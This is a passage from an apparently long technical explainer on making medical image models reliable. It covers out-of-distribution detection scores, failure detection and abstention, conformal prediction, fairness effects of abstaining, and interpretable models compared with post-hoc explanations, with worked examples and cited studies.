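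The external test used skin photographs and endoscopy pictures as its foreign images, but the development data had included both kinds, so the result doesn't show how the gate would handle a type of image absent from that data. It does show that the wrong type of image can be very easy to catch. A retinal photograph of an unfamiliar disease is a different problem, because it has the same round shape and dark corners as other retinal photographs.

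### Scores calculated from the model

Researchers often calculate an OOD score from numbers inside the diagnostic model to detect unfamiliar cases of the right type. A classifier turns an image x into a list of numbers called features, e(x). From these it calculates a number called a logit, f_c(x), for each possible answer c. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the leading answer:

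MSP(x) = max_c [exp f_c(x) / Σ_k exp f_k(x)]

It measures how far the leading answer is ahead of the others, and a low value counts as a sign of an unfamiliar case.

Energy combines the logits without converting them into probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp f_c(x)

The energy score measures how large the logits are overall. Familiar cases tend to have larger logits and therefore lower energy. Suppose a model has two possible answers. Logits of 4 and 1 give the leading answer a probability of 95%, and so do logits of 1 and −2, because the gap is 3 both times. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is therefore the same in both cases, but the energies are −4.05 and −1.05, so the second case is less familiar by the energy score.

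Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead of the logits. The developer records the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix S that describes how the features usually vary. The distance from a new case to the nearest class is

D(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by S⁻¹ makes a gap count for more in a feature that usually varies little. If the features are independent and one has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 5 from the average in that feature adds 25 to the distance. The same gap adds only 0.25 if the standard deviation is 10.

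Each score needs a cut-off, and researchers usually set it so that 95% of familiar cases pass. The false positive rate at this setting, called FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar cases that also pass, since "familiar" counts as the positive result. A perfect gate has an FPR95 of 0%, and a gate that stops cases at random has one of 95%. The cut-off depends on which familiar cases the developer used to set it. If ordinary patients' scans from a hospital's scanner score lower than those cases did, the gate will stop more than 5% of them.

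### Why the scores miss unfamiliar cases

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas cannot make such scores reliable. MSP and energy reflect how sure the model is about which known answer to give, and Mahalanobis distance reflects whether the features look unusual. A case can come from a different distribution even when the model is confident and the features look normal.

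Their example is a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Training rewards it for learning features that separate cats from dogs, but not features that separate both from an airplane. If a photograph of an airplane contains some of the features that distinguish dogs from cats, the classifier may confidently label it a dog. Similarly, a network that learned to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs could confidently label a tumour as one or the other.

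Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network trained to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three trained classes with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance.

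They next measured how much a better formula could help. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, using the correct labels, which a real gate would not have. On the more difficult sets of unfamiliar images, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot. Still, a gate built without the unfamiliar images is unlikely to do better than a classifier trained on them.

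Irrelevant features can also mask useful ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best exposed a particular set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set made detection worse for others, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar images the model will receive cannot choose the features in advance.

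Another problem with scores based on uncertainty is that familiar cases can be hard to classify. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes networks uncertain about which one to name. When Li and colleagues used these scores to distinguish such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, the scores' average FPR95 was over 60%. In a hospital, a gate using these scores could stop an ordinary X-ray with a faint patch that radiologists disagree about and pass a clear image of a disease the model has never seen.

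Shortcuts make detection harder still. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often each bird appeared on its usual background. They then tested the energy score on landscapes with no birds. FPR95 was 60% when the background in training was unrelated to the bird and 74% when it matched 90% of the time. Results varied widely over only four runs, so that rise is weak evidence on its own, but for unrelated pictures of scenes FPR95 rose from 20% to 57%. The networks classified about 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds. A pneumonia model that relies on a portable scanner's tag could likewise accept any tagged image as in-distribution, whatever disease it shows.

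### Attempts to repair the scores

Many researchers have tried to fix these problems, and Li and colleagues tested the main proposals. One is to train several networks and stop the cases on which they disagree. But the networks disagree less as they train on more familiar data, even though unfamiliar cases remain just as unfamiliar. In a related test that estimated uncertainty in a single network's last layer, detection of unfamiliar cases got worse as the training set grew.

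Another proposal is outlier exposure, which trains the model to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. It improved detection of unfamiliar inputs in most of the reported tests but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A hospital with a new scanner would usually rather have the model read the new images correctly than reject them, so the lost accuracy would matter more there than the better detection.

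Developers can also give the model an "anything else" answer. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly labelled bottles and cans as anything else, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the known classes. Larger networks and more varied training data helped, but a very large network trained on internet-scale data still had more than 5% irreducible error on a difficult test.

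A different approach is to model the familiar data directly and stop any case that is improbable under that model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the bottom half. Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement that averages 0 in familiar cases and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A perfect model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although unfamiliar cases are almost never as low as −2. Using it as a gate gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Simply treating higher values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but nobody could know to do that without some idea of what the unfamiliar cases look like.

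Detection also has mathematical limits. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when a detection method will come close to the best possible result given enough training data. They found a necessary condition for this and proved that it cannot happen in some settings. With the single measurement, for example, the training data would be the same if unfamiliar cases averaged −2 instead of 2, but the best gate would have to stop low values instead of high ones.

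Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) find that several negative results become positive if the amount of data needed can vary from problem to problem (non-uniform learnability), instead of one amount having to be enough for every problem of a given type (uniform learnability). This weakens the claim that detection is impossible in principle, but a hospital still has to measure how well its own gate works.

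### Gates for hazards known in advance

The arguments against OOD scores apply most strongly to a check that must catch every kind of unfamiliar input. Hospitals can often predict some of these inputs. For example, a filing error might send an abdominal scan to software that outlines lung tumours, or a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have a scan that appears to show a tumour.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) built RF-Deep, a gate for such hazards, in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*. They noticed that the tumour software usually outlined something even on foreign scans. RF-Deep takes the software's features from the area around each outline and passes them to a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. The forest learns from labelled examples of familiar and foreign scans, and 20 of each were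 enough. The table gives the FPR95 of RF-Deep and the three general scores.

| Foreign scans | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | RF-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, blood clot in the lung | 38.4% | 39.9% | 45.1% | 15.2% |
| Chest, negative for COVID-19 | 49.3% | 43.0% | 58.5% | 25.5% |
| Kidney cancer | 23.3% | 17.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Healthy pancreas | 34.3% | 30.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

Mahalanobis distance caught about 97% of the kidney and pancreas scans without using any out-of-distribution examples. On the chest scans, RF-Deep's labelled examples made a large difference. RF-Deep also worked on two conditions it was not trained on, with an FPR95 of 26% for scans of patients with COVID-19 and 10% for those with breast cancer.

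When the outlined area was small, the version of RF-Deep recommended for general use missed 69% of the blood-clot scans and 54% of the COVID-negative ones. RF-Deep may also rely on a shortcut. The familiar and foreign scans came from different collections, as in the early COVID-19 studies, so the forest may have partly learned to recognise which collection a scan came from. Success on the two new conditions does not rule this out, because those scans came from other collections too.

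### Recent results on medical images

In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, comparing their method, ZIO, with 40 others on more than 14,700 microscope slides of tissue. They treated the two most common types of lung cancer as familiar. ZIO uses a foundation model, a large network already trained on many kinds of tissue image and their written reports. For each familiar cancer, ZIO averages the model's representation of a text description with its representation of one example slide. It classes a new slide as unfamiliar if the slide resembles neither average.

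Far-OOD cases are easy only for some methods. Brain tumours look very different from lung cancer, but on one set of brain-tumour slides MSP and energy still had an FPR95 of about 85%, compared with 33% for Mahalanobis distance and 5% for ZIO. All the methods started from the same foundation model, but the general scores came from a further classifier trained only to tell the two lung cancers apart. Their poor results fit Li and colleagues' argument that such training does not require a classifier to keep the information a gate needs.

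ZIO was less successful with rarer types of lung cancer (AUROC 0.87) than with non-cancerous lung conditions (over 0.97). Mahalanobis distance, the best of the leading alternatives on the rare cancers, reached 0.80. A missed warning for a rare cancer could do real harm, because the model can only choose between two wrong diagnoses.

If nobody can list the unfamiliar cases in advance, a hospital could label a few as they arrive. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, tested this idea on two sets of skin images and two of tissue slides. CHILD works on top of an existing detector and uses the detector's scores so far to estimate the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases. It then sends a physician cases just on the familiar side, where the detector is most likely to miss an unfamiliar one. It stores the features of each reviewed case. When a later case resembles one the physician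 found to be unfamiliar, CHILD shifts the later case's score towards unfamiliar.

When Ye and colleagues simulated physician review of 5% of cases, using the benchmark's labels as the physicians' answers, average FPR95 fell from 72.63% to 60.26%. Real physicians would make some mistakes. Most of the gain came from one set of tissue slides, where FPR95 fell from 51% to 22%, and one set of skin images, where it fell from 85% to 68%. On the other two sets it fell by two points or less. Choosing the reviewed cases at random and using their labels in the same way gave an average of 62.5%, so the labels mattered much more than how the cases were chosen.

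Suppose 1,900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar cases arrive at a gate with an FPR95 of 60%. The gate stops 5% of the familiar cases, which makes 95 false alarms. It catches 40 unfamiliar cases and passes the other 60. Staff examine 135 cases to find 40 that the model should not assess. Of the 1,865 cases that reach the model, 3.2% are unfamiliar, compared with 5% if there were no gate. With an FPR95 of 72.63%, the gate would catch only about 27 of the unfamiliar cases.

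CHILD's reviews would add up to 100 cases to the physicians' work, since the gate might already have stopped some of them. The reviews would probably also catch a few of the 60, because CHILD selects cases that the gate tends to pass. If only 10 of the 2,000 cases were unfamiliar, the same gate would catch four of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

A gate like this can reduce the number of bad cases but cannot justify trusting the model on every case that passes. Simple checks should come first, followed by narrow detectors for the hazards a hospital expects. A general score is worth adding if it catches enough of the remaining bad cases to outweigh the false alarms. The hospital can test this by running the gate on past local cases, including both ordinary ones and ones with diseases missing from the training data.

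### What happens to refused cases

A gate can also be too strict. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google introduced a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed its use at eleven clinics and interviewed the nurses who took the photographs (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The system rejected photographs below a high standard of quality. Nurses working quickly in poorly lit rooms often could not meet it, so they had to retake photographs or send patients to a specialist elsewhere. The gate prevented some unreliable grades, but it also created extra work for nurses and extra journeys for patients who might have had healthy eyes.

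Suppose a clinic screens 100 people a day and the model would refer eight of them for disease. If the gate refuses ten photographs at random and every refusal leads to a referral, the specialists receive about 17 patients instead of eight. Asking the nurses to grade the refused images would not easily solve this, because Beede and colleagues found that nurses' ability to assess such photographs varied.

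*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later study of the system in Thailand's national screening programme. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images, so the figure doesn't show how many referrals the quality gate caused. As a safety measure, regional specialists checked every image, including those the system had accepted.

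Before switching a gate on, a hospital should count how many cases the gate would refuse on a normal day and check that someone has time to assess them. A silent trial can also show whether the gate is too strict. The hospital lets the model grade the refused photographs too and compares its grades with a specialist's. If the model is nearly as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, the hospital can lower the quality standard and spare patients the extra visit.

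## Measuring confidence and letting the model abstain

A case can pass every check for unfamiliar inputs and still get a wrong answer. The training data may include thousands of X-rays much like a new patient's, but if the patch on her lung is faint, the model can miss it. A model can also correctly read an image from a scanner absent from its training data. Hospitals therefore need failure detection as well as OOD detection. Failure detection estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, whatever the cause. The model can then abstain by withholding its least confident answers and leaving those cases to staff.

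### Wrong answers on familiar cases

Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, trained networks on one large collection of chest X-rays and tested them on 42,918 images of other patients from the same collection. They rotated each test image by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions, measured how far its features moved, and sorted the images into four groups from steadiest to least steady. After they matched the groups' disease rates, one network detected 83% of collapsed lungs in the steadiest group and 54% in the least steady. Its average confidence was higher in the least steady group (90%) than in the steadiest (77%).

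Those averages exaggerate the problem, because the extra confidence was all on patients without a collapsed lung. For patients who had one, average confidence was 82% in the steadiest group and 78% in the least steady, which is still high for a network that missed almost half of them. AUROC was higher in the least steady group, so a lower operating threshold there might have recovered many of the missed cases. Shu and colleagues did not test whether rotation finds errors better than confidence does.

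Software that outlines organs and lesions can also fail on scans like those it was trained on. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), a network's outlines were usually accurate on scans from the training distribution, but it failed on several scans of COVID-19 and kidney tumours.

### Ways to score an answer

The simplest score is MSP, the probability a network gives its leading answer. The main alternatives need more than one calculation per case.

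An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately, usually from different random starting points. If five networks put the risk of pneumonia at 95%, 90%, 85%, 60% and 20%, the ensemble's estimate is the average, 70%, and the wide spread is a reason to distrust it. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with less computation by running one network several times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and averaging the results.

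Test-time augmentation varies the input instead of the network. The software makes several slightly altered copies of an image, for example by rotating or brightening it, and runs the network on each. If the answer changes, the original answer is suspect.

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing every logit by the same number, T, before softmax:

p_c = exp(f_c / T) / Σ_k exp(f_k / T)

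For two answers with logits of 4 and 1, a temperature (T) of 3 lowers the leading answer's probability from 95% to 73%. The developer chooses the T that makes predicted probabilities match observed frequencies most closely on held-out cases.

Better calibration does not necessarily make errors easier to find. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, give the example of two models that always make the same predictions. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second has confidence scores only between 90% and 100%, but they rank the cases in the same order. The second is very poorly calibrated, yet both models' scores separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, because the separation depends only on the ranking.

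Bernhardt and colleagues add that temperature scaling leaves failure detection unchanged. This is exactly true only when there are two possible answers. With three, logits of 3, 0 and 0 for one input give its leading answer 91% confidence, while logits of 2, 0 and −10 for another give 88%. At a temperature of 2, these fall to 69% and 73%, which reverses their ranking.

### Choosing when to abstain

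The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 X-rays, sorted by the model's confidence. The last column gives the error rate if the model answers the cases in that row and the rows above it, and abstains on the rest.

| Confidence | Images | Wrong answers | Error rate down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 95% to 99% | 200 | 12 | 3.3% |
| 85% to 95% | 200 | 20 | 5.0% |
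| 70% to 85% | 100 | 20 | 6.7% |
| Below 70% | 100 | 40 | 10.0% |

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. If a model had a 10% error rate across all cases and its confidence were unrelated to correctness, its risk would be about 10% at every level of coverage.

Researchers summarise the curve in two ways. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes the area under it, AURC, as the average error rate as the model goes from answering only its most confident case to answering all of them. The failure-detection AUROC, about 0.80 here, is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Bernhardt and colleagues prefer the AUROC for comparing confidence scores, because a more accurate model gets a lower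 AURC even if its confidence is no better at exposing errors. A hospital choosing between whole products cares about both accuracy and confidence, so the curve is more useful to it.

If the hospital will accept an error rate of 5%, it could use the 85% threshold in the table, which withholds 200 images and catches 60 of the 100 errors. But the 5.0% error rate on the remaining images comes from one sample, and the true rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. A stricter test is to calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were 5%. That probability is about 3% for the 95% threshold, with 20 errors in 600 answers, and about 0.2% for the 99% threshold, with eight errors in 400 answers.

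Trying five thresholds also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a lucky pass, say 5%, by the number of thresholds. Each threshold must then pass at 1%, and only the 99% threshold does, so the model answers on 400 images instead of 800.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) applies this correction to 315 rules at once, using between 250 and 1,000 labelled images. If the acceptable chance of wrongly passing any of them is 5%, a rule that makes no errors needs 171 answers to meet a 5% error target, so a hospital with little data should try very few rules. The experiments used only familiar images, so they do not show that a threshold chosen this way holds after a shift.

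An error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. If 3% of patients have a disease, a model that clears everyone has an error rate of 3% and meets the target without abstaining. The hospital should therefore draw separate curves for missed cases and false alarms.

### Which scores find errors best

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs, mostly without distribution shift. No method consistently beat maximum softmax probability (MSP). Ensembles of three networks were more accurate than single networks, but not consistently better at flagging their remaining errors. Every dataset had a failure-detection AUROC above 0.75. But at a threshold where staff would recheck 20% of the correct answers, the share of errors missed was still very high for most datasets.

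In a larger comparison, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) used test-time augmentation, altering each image in six mild ways and scoring how consistent the model's answer and confidence remained. On clean images, maximum softmax probability (MSP) detected errors better than this score in every family of networks. For one common family, the difference in AUROC was 0.057, and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

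They also proved a bound that explains why the extra runs add so little. An alteration can change a network's answer only if it moves the logits by at least the gap between the top two logits divided by √2. With top logits of 4 and 1, the gap is 3, so the logits must move by at least 2.1. Answers that flip therefore tend to have small gaps, and these answers already get low confidence scores under MSP. Consistency could still help if the logits moved further for wrong answers than for right ones with the same gap, but the distance moved barely predicted errors (AUROC 0.515). Consistency did help on noisy images and on images that an attacker had altered to fool the network. The benefit under noise did not carry over to kinds of shift absent from the data used to fit the method.

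*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) is the most direct test of medical shifts. It compares nine confidence scores on chest X-rays, skin lesions, cell microscopy and lung nodules, and defines a silent failure as a wrong answer with high confidence. The table gives the AURC of four scores as a percentage, where lower is better.

| Score | Chest X-rays, familiar | Chest X-rays, other sources | Skin lesions, familiar | Skin lesions, new types | Lung nodules, familiar | Lung nodules, new types |
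|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 15.3 | 23.1 | 0.5 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| MSP averaged over dropout runs | 14.9 | 22.1 | 0.5 | 49.3 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| ConfidNet, an added network that predicts confidence | 15.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 51.1 | 5.8 | 15.7 |
| Network trained to report its own confidence | 14.7 | 23.5 | 0.8 | 45.5 | 5.0 | 20.2 |

No published alternative beat MSP across all conditions, which matches the result of an earlier comparison outside medicine. Averaging MSP over dropout runs was the best method overall, but the improvement was small compared with the damage from the shifts. The network that output its own confidence estimate was better than MSP on new types of skin lesion and much worse on new types of lung nodule. It was also the best method when the new skin images came from one hospital, but not when they came from another. A hospital therefore can't assume that the best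 method at another site will be the best at its own.

The result for new skin lesions is so bad because some of them looked like the wrong class. Bungert and colleagues show benign lesions with the rough skin and irregular shapes that malignant lesions had in the training data. A network can assign high confidence to the wrong class for such an image. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) found a similar pattern in everyday photographs when networks met new subtypes of a familiar class. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on three of four datasets, while confidence fell by no more than 16 points on any dataset. The failure-detection AUROC also fell. Lowering every confidence by the same rule cannot repair that, because the confidence scores rank the cases in the wrong order.

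Abstention can lower accuracy under a distribution shift. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested several uncertainty methods on tissue slides from new clinics and scanners. With one method, accuracy on the remaining cases fell as it rejected more of them, because it was discarding the better answers.

Newer methods may do better than MSP. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) check whether an image's features are typical of the class the network chose, including features that hardly affect the network's confidence. On everyday images, they report matching or beating MSP in 382 of 385 shifted settings, with the largest gains on natural shifts. On medical images, Steinmetz and colleagues found in a large 2026 benchmark that no single score was best across settings, according to Kalita and Singh. MSP is the sensible default, and a vendor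 who charges for something more elaborate should show that it does better on local cases.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers and guarantees how often, on average, the list will include the right one. The hospital needs calibration cases that played no part in training and whose correct answers it knows. For each one, it calculates a score:

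s = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct answer

Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration cases and accepts that the list will omit the right answer 10% of the time. It takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the cut-off, q. For a new patient, it lists every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.7, any answer with a probability of 30% or more goes on the list. If the model gives a patient 92% for pneumonia and 5% for a tumour, the list contains only pneumonia. If it gives 50% and 40%, the list contains both. The model can abstain whenever the list has more than one answer, or none.

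The 90th score is the right choice because of where the new patient's score could rank when added to the other 99. Nobody knows the new score, because it depends on the correct diagnosis. But if the 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to land in each of the 100 positions. The list includes the correct diagnosis if the new score is no higher than q, which happens when it lands in one of the lowest 90 positions. The probability of this is 90%, and ties can only raise it.

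*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets the cut-off at the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the error target, and the brackets mean rounding up. With only eight cases and a 10% target, the position is nine, but there are only eight scores, so the list has to include every possible answer.

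The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model produces longer lists than a good one.

The guarantee is also only an average over new patients and over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 calibration cases, the true rate for a particular hospital could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%. And the guarantee does not apply to the short lists alone. Suppose a model choosing between two answers lists both for 400 of 1,000 patients and only one for the other 600. If 100 lists omit the right answer, all 100 must be among the 600, so when a doctor sees a single answer, it is wrong 17% of the time, not 10%.

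The lists can be much less accurate for some groups of patients than they are on average. If they include the right answer for 95% of a group that makes up nine tenths of patients, and for 45% of everyone else, the overall rate is 90%. A hospital can calibrate the lists separately for each group if it has enough cases in each.

A shift breaks the guarantee because the new patient is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the small group in this example makes up half the patients at another hospital, the rate there is 70%, even though the model works as well for each group as before.

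### Adjusting the cut-off for a new site

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which can correct for this kind of change. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to how common such patients are at the new site divided by how common they are among the calibration cases. Here the large group falls from 90% of patients to 50%, giving each of its cases a weight of 0.56, while the small group rises from 10% to 50%, for a weight of 5. The cut-off is the score at which the running total of weights reaches 90% of the whole, which includes the new patient's own weight. Because the small group has higher scores and now counts for more, the cut-off rises and the lists get longer.

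The theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires that the hospital know the ratio between the new and old distributions of inputs, that the relationship between inputs and answers, P(y|x), be the same at both sites, and that every kind of patient at the new site have some chance of appearing in the calibration data. Weighting by inputs therefore cannot correct for a shift like the one at the invented hospital B, where P(y|x) changed along with the prevalence, and it does not help with a disease absent from the calibration cases.

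Weighting also reduces the effective size of the calibration sample and makes the results more variable, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains. The usual formula for effective size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. With the weights above, 1,000 calibration cases have an effective size of about 360.

The hospital has to estimate the ratio, which requires inputs from the new site but no diagnoses. This is feasible for a few variables, such as age and ward, but much harder for whole images. When two sites' X-rays are as easy to tell apart as those in Zech and colleagues' study, almost no calibration image resembles the new ones closely enough to receive a useful weight.

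### Confidence that a language model states in words

A language model can add "I am 90% sure" to a diagnosis, but it produces that phrase in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may not reflect its chance of being right. A hospital can check by asking the model for a percentage with every answer on its private test list and drawing a risk-coverage curve. If the model claims 90% or 95% on almost every case, right or wrong, no threshold will separate the errors from the correct answers.

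Another option is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty. This misses errors that the model makes every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this kind of error in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' asthma experiment when it had to answer with a letter.

Models also differ in how readily they abstain, as the tests with missing images showed, so a hospital that relies on a model's refusals has to retest them after each update.

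### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Average accuracy usually rises when a model withholds its least confident answers, but some patients may not benefit. The invented figures below are for a model that uses the same confidence threshold for every patient.

| | Large group | Small group | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong if the model answers everyone | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 120 (12%) |
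| Answers withheld | 180 | 30 | 210 |
| Wrong answers among those withheld | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Wrong among the answers shown | 18 of 720 (2.5%) | 24 of 70 (34%) | 42 of 790 (5.3%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, while the small group's rises from 30% to 34%. This can happen when the model relies on a shortcut that favors the wrong answer for the small group. Its errors in that group pass the threshold because they have high confidence scores, while it withholds correct answers that score too low.

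*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed this effect and warned that it is easy to miss, because abstention appears to work unless someone checks each group. It also found that abstention can work well when a model is equally accurate for every group before abstaining. Improving the model's accuracy for the small group should therefore come before choosing a threshold.

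A model may withhold far more answers from one group than from another, even when the answers it does show are equally accurate for both. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, and argues that sending uncertain cases to people is far from neutral. Patients whose cases are sent on lose whatever benefit the model offers and depend on an unaided decision, which may be slower or less accurate.

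Shu and colleagues suggest sending clinicians the quarter of X-rays with the least steady predictions, partly to make care fairer. In their data, 20% of the images in that quarter were of Black patients and 9% were of Hispanic patients, compared with 14% and 4% in the steadiest quarter. Whether the extra review helps these patients depends on who does it and how long they wait for it. For each group, a hospital should record how many answers the model withholds, how many of the answers it shows are wrong, and how the withheld cases turn out.

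## Choosing between an interpretable model and an explained black box

Even when a model is confident enough to answer, someone has to decide whether to act on the answer, and that is easier if they can see what it is based on. The choice is between an interpretable model and a black box with a post-hoc explanation for each output.

### Points, rules and curves

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. Rudin shows one with five items that predicts whether a released prisoner will be rearrested within three years. Being 18 to 24 adds a point, having at least two prior arrests adds another, and being 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

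An algorithm can choose the points by minimising

average prediction error + λ × number of items used

where each item's points must be a whole number from −10 to 10, and λ is the price of adding an item. The search is hard because of the whole numbers. Doctors have built hundreds of such scores by hand, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables before an algorithm helped him finish.

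A rule list is a series of if-then statements applied in order. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list, produced one from Florida data that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS penalises each rule it adds, and with the penalty λ set to 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

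A generalised additive model (GAM) gives every input its own curve and adds up the heights:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses curves to estimate the risk of dying from pneumonia. The starting value is about −2.2, a risk of 10%. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the fever adds exactly 1 and the other terms cancel out, an 86-year-old's total is −0.85, a risk of 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the age curve subtracts 0.27 and the risk is 19%. A fuller version of the model also has terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which a reader can inspect as a coloured grid.

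### Readable designs for images

Individual pixels mean nothing to a reader, so a model that assigns points or curves to them isn't interpretable. A concept bottleneck model instead uses a network to estimate a list of findings that experts have named, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and a simpler model to predict the diagnosis from those findings alone. A radiologist who disagrees with a finding can change it and see how the diagnosis changes.

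Training this kind of model requires images with every finding labelled, and its first step is still a black box. If that step outputs probabilities instead of yes-or-no findings, a value of 0.62 for fluid can also reflect other information, such as which hospital took the image.

Rudin describes another design, the prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, it scores how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows, then takes a weighted sum of the scores. The network actually calculates its prediction from these comparisons. But it also learned what counts as similar, so a reader cannot tell whether two patches of lung match because of the tissue or because the same scanner took both images.

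### How Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP work

Grad-CAM makes a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. It uses the grids of numbers, A₁, A₂ and so on, in one of the network's last layers. For each grid, the software calculates how much the score for the chosen diagnosis would change if the grid's values rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get a weight, αₖ. The map is

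max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

at each position, stretched to the size of the image. These grids are often only 7 by 7, so one cell can cover a large part of a lung. The map shows where the network found its evidence without showing what the evidence was. In one example of Rudin's, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

LIME explains one case by making many altered copies of it, running the black box on them all, and fitting a short linear formula to the outputs. Copies closest to the original count most in the fit. The weights in the formula are the explanation, and they depend on how the software makes the copies and measures closeness. Some copies may have combinations of values that no real patient has.

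SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose the average risk is 10%, and the estimate for a patient would be 20% given only her age, 30% given only her creatinine, and 60% given both. Age adds 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 20. Creatinine adds 20 or 40, so its share is 30. Together they account for the 50-point difference between her estimate and the average risk.

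Forty-six inputs have about 70 trillion combinations, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. To leave an input out, it commonly fills in values from other patients, which can again create unrealistic cases. Cinà, Röber and colleagues note in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that attackers can exploit this kind of weakness in SHAP, and that the recommended defence is to keep OOD samples out of the calculation.

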